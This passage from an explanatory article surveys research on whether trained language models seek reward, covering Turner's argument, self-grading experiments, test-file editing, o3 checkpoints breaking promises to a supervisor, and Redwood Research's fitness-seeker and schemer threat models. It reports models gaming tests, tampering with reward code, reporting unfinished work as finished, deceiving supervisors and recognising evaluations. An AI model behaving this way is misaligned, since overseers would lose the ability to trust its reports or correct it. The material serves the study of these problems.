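Turner's essay limits its argument to policy-gradient training without a world model. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but knows of no trained system that approaches AIXI as it improves. He expects reward to become a weaker, secondary motive in capable agents. He also admits that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza they didn't enjoy.

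Training on varied tasks could make reward a stronger motive. If 1,000 rounds of training are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit of working out what earns reward could help in every round, while a habit that helps with only one kind of task can be useful in just 10. Turner mentions this possibility but notes that the same training also favours agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In 2022 he had not yet analysed what happens when the network starts out as a language model.

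### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025 language models were often cheating on tests, and many people saw this as evidence against Turner's view. He replied in December 2025 that nearly all of this cheating was specification gaming, which means passing the tests in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected answers into the program. A model that optimised reward for its own sake would instead try to overwrite the score or search for whatever input its grader rated highest.

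Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, which seemed unlikely. But a language model learns from text about reward before reward training begins, so reward training can reinforce thoughts about it. Some of that text describes clever AI systems as pursuing reward, and the model may come to act like one. Turner added that it would probably be easy to make such a model deliberately. Anthropic has since done so with a version of its model Claude, according to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*.

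Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a reward optimiser, and described a result that would prove him wrong. Given a choice between getting more reward and completing its task, a model would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in many different situations. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and have learned to do this without being told or shown how to maximise reward.

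Some readers thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 already optimised reward in a weak sense. It seemed to aim at solving the task, but its standard for a solution was closer to what earned reward than to what people had intended. They doubted that it would bypass the task and set its own reward directly if it could.

Others asked why the difference mattered, since a deployed model often has no reward signal to overwrite. One answer was that developers who expected a true reward optimiser would work harder to secure the reward process. Future models may also keep learning after release, and would then still have a reward signal to protect.

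The boundary between the task and the scoring can also be hard to draw. A reader mentioned a model that had to speed up a function and changed the timer to report zero. The timer could count as part of either. Another critic thought Turner had analysed the wrong kind of system, because a language model has learned from human writing to imitate people, and people do plan ahead for reward.

### Models that grade themselves

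*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
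|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside grading |
| Honest | Yes | Outside grading |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The paper first proves a result similar to Ring and Orseau's on the delusion box. An ideal reward maximiser will always manipulate its reward if it can do so at every step and get the maximum of 1 each time. If honest work earns at most 0.2 on average, an honest step loses at least 0.8 compared with manipulation, whatever the discount factor.

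In the self-grade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here means how closely a summary's wording matched a reference summary.

On summaries, the self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average. About 0.55 of that gap was ordinary overconfidence, which was present even when the grades had no effect on reward. Making the grade the reward added the other 0.37. The gap for film reviews was only about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer there whether an answer is right. Mistral overrated its arithmetic answers but still got 75 per cent of them right, so inflating grades didn't always mean giving up on the task.

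The proof is about an agent that plans, but the model was trained with a simple policy gradient, which made high grades more likely without any planning. The quality of the summary didn't affect the reward, so training didn't push the model to write better summaries. This is a case of reward hijacking because the model controlled its reward signal, but the experimenters had given it that control.

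### Cheating, tampering and seeking reward

Tampering was less direct in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). The researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery and progressing to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code of its own reward function. The model changed the code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his prediction, though the evidence is fairly old and comes from a model much weaker than current ones.

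*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models in four environments with built-in flaws, which the models often learned to exploit. Some behaved safely only when a situation looked like a test, some overstated how likely their answers were to be correct, some copied text to raise an automatic score, and some changed a score field that the environment had left exposed. In some cases their normal performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who looked only at performance would have missed the problem. The exploits carried over to other situations only to a limited extent.

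Models also cheat outside experiments designed to tempt them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3 often exploited the test environment on research engineering tasks, as *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that exaggerate what they have done, leave out problems and report unfinished work as finished. They do this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check.

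A single example makes these behaviours easier to tell apart. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts lists, and its reward is the share of ten tests the program passes.

- If the model writes the ten expected answers into the program, this is specification gaming. The tests still run as intended.
- If it edits the test file so that every program passes, this is reward hijacking.
- If it writes a proper sorting program only because it expects the tests to demand one, it is reward-seeking, although its program looks the same as an honest one.

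Whether a model seeks reward is therefore determined by what its behaviour depends on. A model can game a test out of habit without representing a grader. In a 2016 example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race, although it had no concept of a grader.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to measure this dependence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. "Grader" here also covers the scoring of later tests and the monitoring of a model in use.

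A model's written reasoning sometimes shows such beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, gives an example from a late stage of o3's training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should follow the grader, so it answered 4.

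But a model can act on a belief without writing it down. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. The researchers could instead tell the model in the prompt what the grader rewards, but capable models often recognise this as a test and act as they think the testers would like.

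Højmark and colleagues instead change the model's beliefs through further training. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that present a fictional claim as true. One set might state that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in Python code, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. Python treats the two as equivalent. The documents never show a model following either preference, so the model can't learn the behaviour by copying it.

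The researchers train a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed. They then give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses single quotation marks:

gap = R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single).

R is the share of answers that use mostly single quotation marks. If R is 80 per cent for one copy and 30 per cent for the other, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the leadership would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

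Without the opposing party, the result would be ambiguous, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and adopt it to please them. This happened in early trials, where one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership agreed with the law, and adopted the style.

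Most of the study's averages use log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 100 per cent has little room to rise. Increases from 50 to 90 per cent and from 90 to 98.8 per cent both multiply the odds by about 9, which is a change of about 2.2 in log-odds.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this is partly because the original model already favoured the grader and partly because the training was weak. Comparing two versions of the same model is therefore more reliable than relying on a single gap, which may also reflect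 differences in how convincing the documents are.

### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of the model that OpenAI saved at different stages of o3's reinforcement learning. This training run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They included European Union law because it has little relevance to how a model writes code. The four parties form six pairs. The researchers tested each pair on three features of coding style, with two directions for each preference, so each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, or 144 across all checkpoints.

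Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on two others. The researchers found that none of the other explanations they checked accounted for the change, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer.

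They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In the promise task, a model can finish its work only by using a certain editing tool, but to get permission it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The models broke their promise at the following rates.

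| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A model that acted only to keep promises would have kept them in both cases. The late checkpoint broke fewer promises in the second case, whereas a model that followed only the leadership's wishes would have broken more.

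In one transcript, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It considered reporting honestly that it couldn't finish, but reasoned that the grader's tests would then fail. It made the promise, called its own plan deception and used the tool.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't introduce this dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered it, perhaps because they mention honesty so often. In a second task, where the model could avoid trouble only by falsifying a report to regulators, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

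Each of these rates comes from a single trained copy. In one earlier setting, the researchers trained five copies on largely overlapping sets of documents, and the final results ranged from 82 to 86 per cent, so differences between copies are unlikely to explain a gap of 78 points. But all the checkpoints come from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also warn that models don't always recall the documents during complicated tasks, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the method failed.

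Anthropic has found similar evidence. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been helping the model to earn reward.

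### Models that learned to edit their tests

Redwood Research supplied two more models for the study, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. It had trained both by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic tests. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

Højmark and colleagues call editing the test files reward hacking, a term that many researchers also use for specification gaming. But the test files were part of what produced the reward, so editing them is closer to reward hijacking than writing an unintended solution is.

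The researchers measured each model's gap on whether to build a list in one compact expression or in a loop, which is a question of style. Averaged over the three parties that opposed the grader, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

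The documents never mentioned test files, and a model that had learned only to edit test files would not be expected to follow the grader's preferences about lists. The result suggests that training on one kind of cheating made the models, especially gpt-oss-120b, more likely to do what the grader prefers in general. On the promise task, however, Kimi K2.5 showed no such increase, and the estimates were very uncertain.

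Developers could therefore treat a sudden increase in the gap during training as a warning sign that they are rewarding something they didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues suggest this use but haven't tested it.

### Reward as an end or as a means

The gap can't show why a model follows its grader. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake. Another might want something else, such as keeping its present goals, and seek approval because a low score would lead to further training that could change them. Both do what they believe the grader rewards while the grader has power over them, so they could have the same gap. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

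The two models would behave differently once approval stopped being useful. If the second became certain that nobody could retrain it, it would have no reason to please a grader, while the first might still look for one. Testing this would require convincing a model that nobody could retrain it, and capable models are often suspicious of tests.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment in which o3 checkpoints received a short prompt with an instruction and a hint that an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, whether the hint mentioned a reward, a score or a grade. It didn't follow the hint when the number was labelled as a cost or a loss, so it was responding to what the label meant. The late checkpoint could also decode a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

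The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included an explanation that doing so would be misaligned, or a warning that a person would read its reasoning. When it followed the hint despite the warning, it had sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. The released version of o3, which had received safety training, followed the hint less often.

One commenter thought this behaviour was evidence that the late checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to cheat so openly when developers could notice and retrain it. An author replied that the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to think that open cheating would lead to bad consequences for it. It might also have judged, perhaps correctly, that developers wouldn't do much about cheating in such a simple test. And a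 model that first sought reward to serve some other goal could later seek it out of habit, without thinking about that goal. The author concluded that nobody can currently tell which kind of model this is.

The o3 results don't settle Turner's prediction either. The late checkpoint broke its promise to finish the task, so it didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. It also didn't tamper with the reward signal. But its choices depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, and a trained habit of producing high-scoring answers doesn't fully explain that.

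### Motives close to reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that if training can produce models that want reward, it can also produce models that want something closely related. Such a model might want a high return on its current action (the discounted rewards that follow it), or it might want to be the version that developers deploy. The essay calls all these models fitness-seekers because they aim at whatever leads training or developers to keep them. A schemer wants to be kept only as a means to some further goal.

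A fitness-seeker's simple goal works in every training task, as a schemer's does. But a schemer also has to remember why it is cooperating with training. If that reasoning never improves its score, training may gradually remove the reasoning and turn the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

Developers could look for these motives with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They would put a model on an isolated computer, truthfully offer it full control of its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

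| What the model wants | Expected behaviour if it believes the offer |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Takes the reward |
| A high return on its current action | Takes the reward |
| To be deployed | Declines, to avoid being rejected |
| A long-term goal that requires influence | Declines, to avoid being rejected |

The first two models behave the same way during most language-model training, where a single reward arrives at the end of each episode, so every action in the episode has the same return. Developers could distinguish the two models by adding a rating for each action.

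Whether a model wants reward for a single action or for a whole episode could matter for safety. A model probably can't seize power with a single action, but it has more room to act over an episode. It may also regard its entire deployment as one episode, which would make it much like the far-sighted agent that Cohen and colleagues warn about.

Some training methods favour models that give no extra weight to very large rewards. Many algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action. Suppose that any return above 2 produces the largest update allowed. A 10 per cent chance of 100 has an expected return of 10, so a model that maximised its expected return would choose it over a certain return of 2. But the gamble would produce the largest update only one time in ten, while the safe choice would produce one nearly as large every time. Training would therefore tend to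 reinforce the safe choice more.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) explains why many fitness-seekers may be less dangerous than schemers. Developers can often satisfy them without giving up much, for example by granting the reward. Each copy seeks reward for itself, so one copy might report another's misbehaviour if that earned it enough reward. Many would also try to take reward as soon as they could, which would make their motives easier to notice.

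A fitness-seeker would work hard only where it expected someone to check. Its research on AI safety could therefore look convincing but be wrong, because mistakes in that kind of work are hard to find. Developers could improve the research by rewarding it more accurately, even late in training, because the model would already know how to pursue a high score and would only need to learn what now gets one.

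A model's motives could also change after deployment. If one copy adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it might pass that goal on to other copies through shared memory. A test before release would not detect a goal that appeared later.

Redwood Research warns that if developers find a reward-seeking model and train it until it passes their tests, they could make matters worse. The model might learn only to disbelieve offers of reward, or the training might favour a model that hides its motives in order to be deployed. Either way, the training would remove the behaviour that let developers notice the problem.
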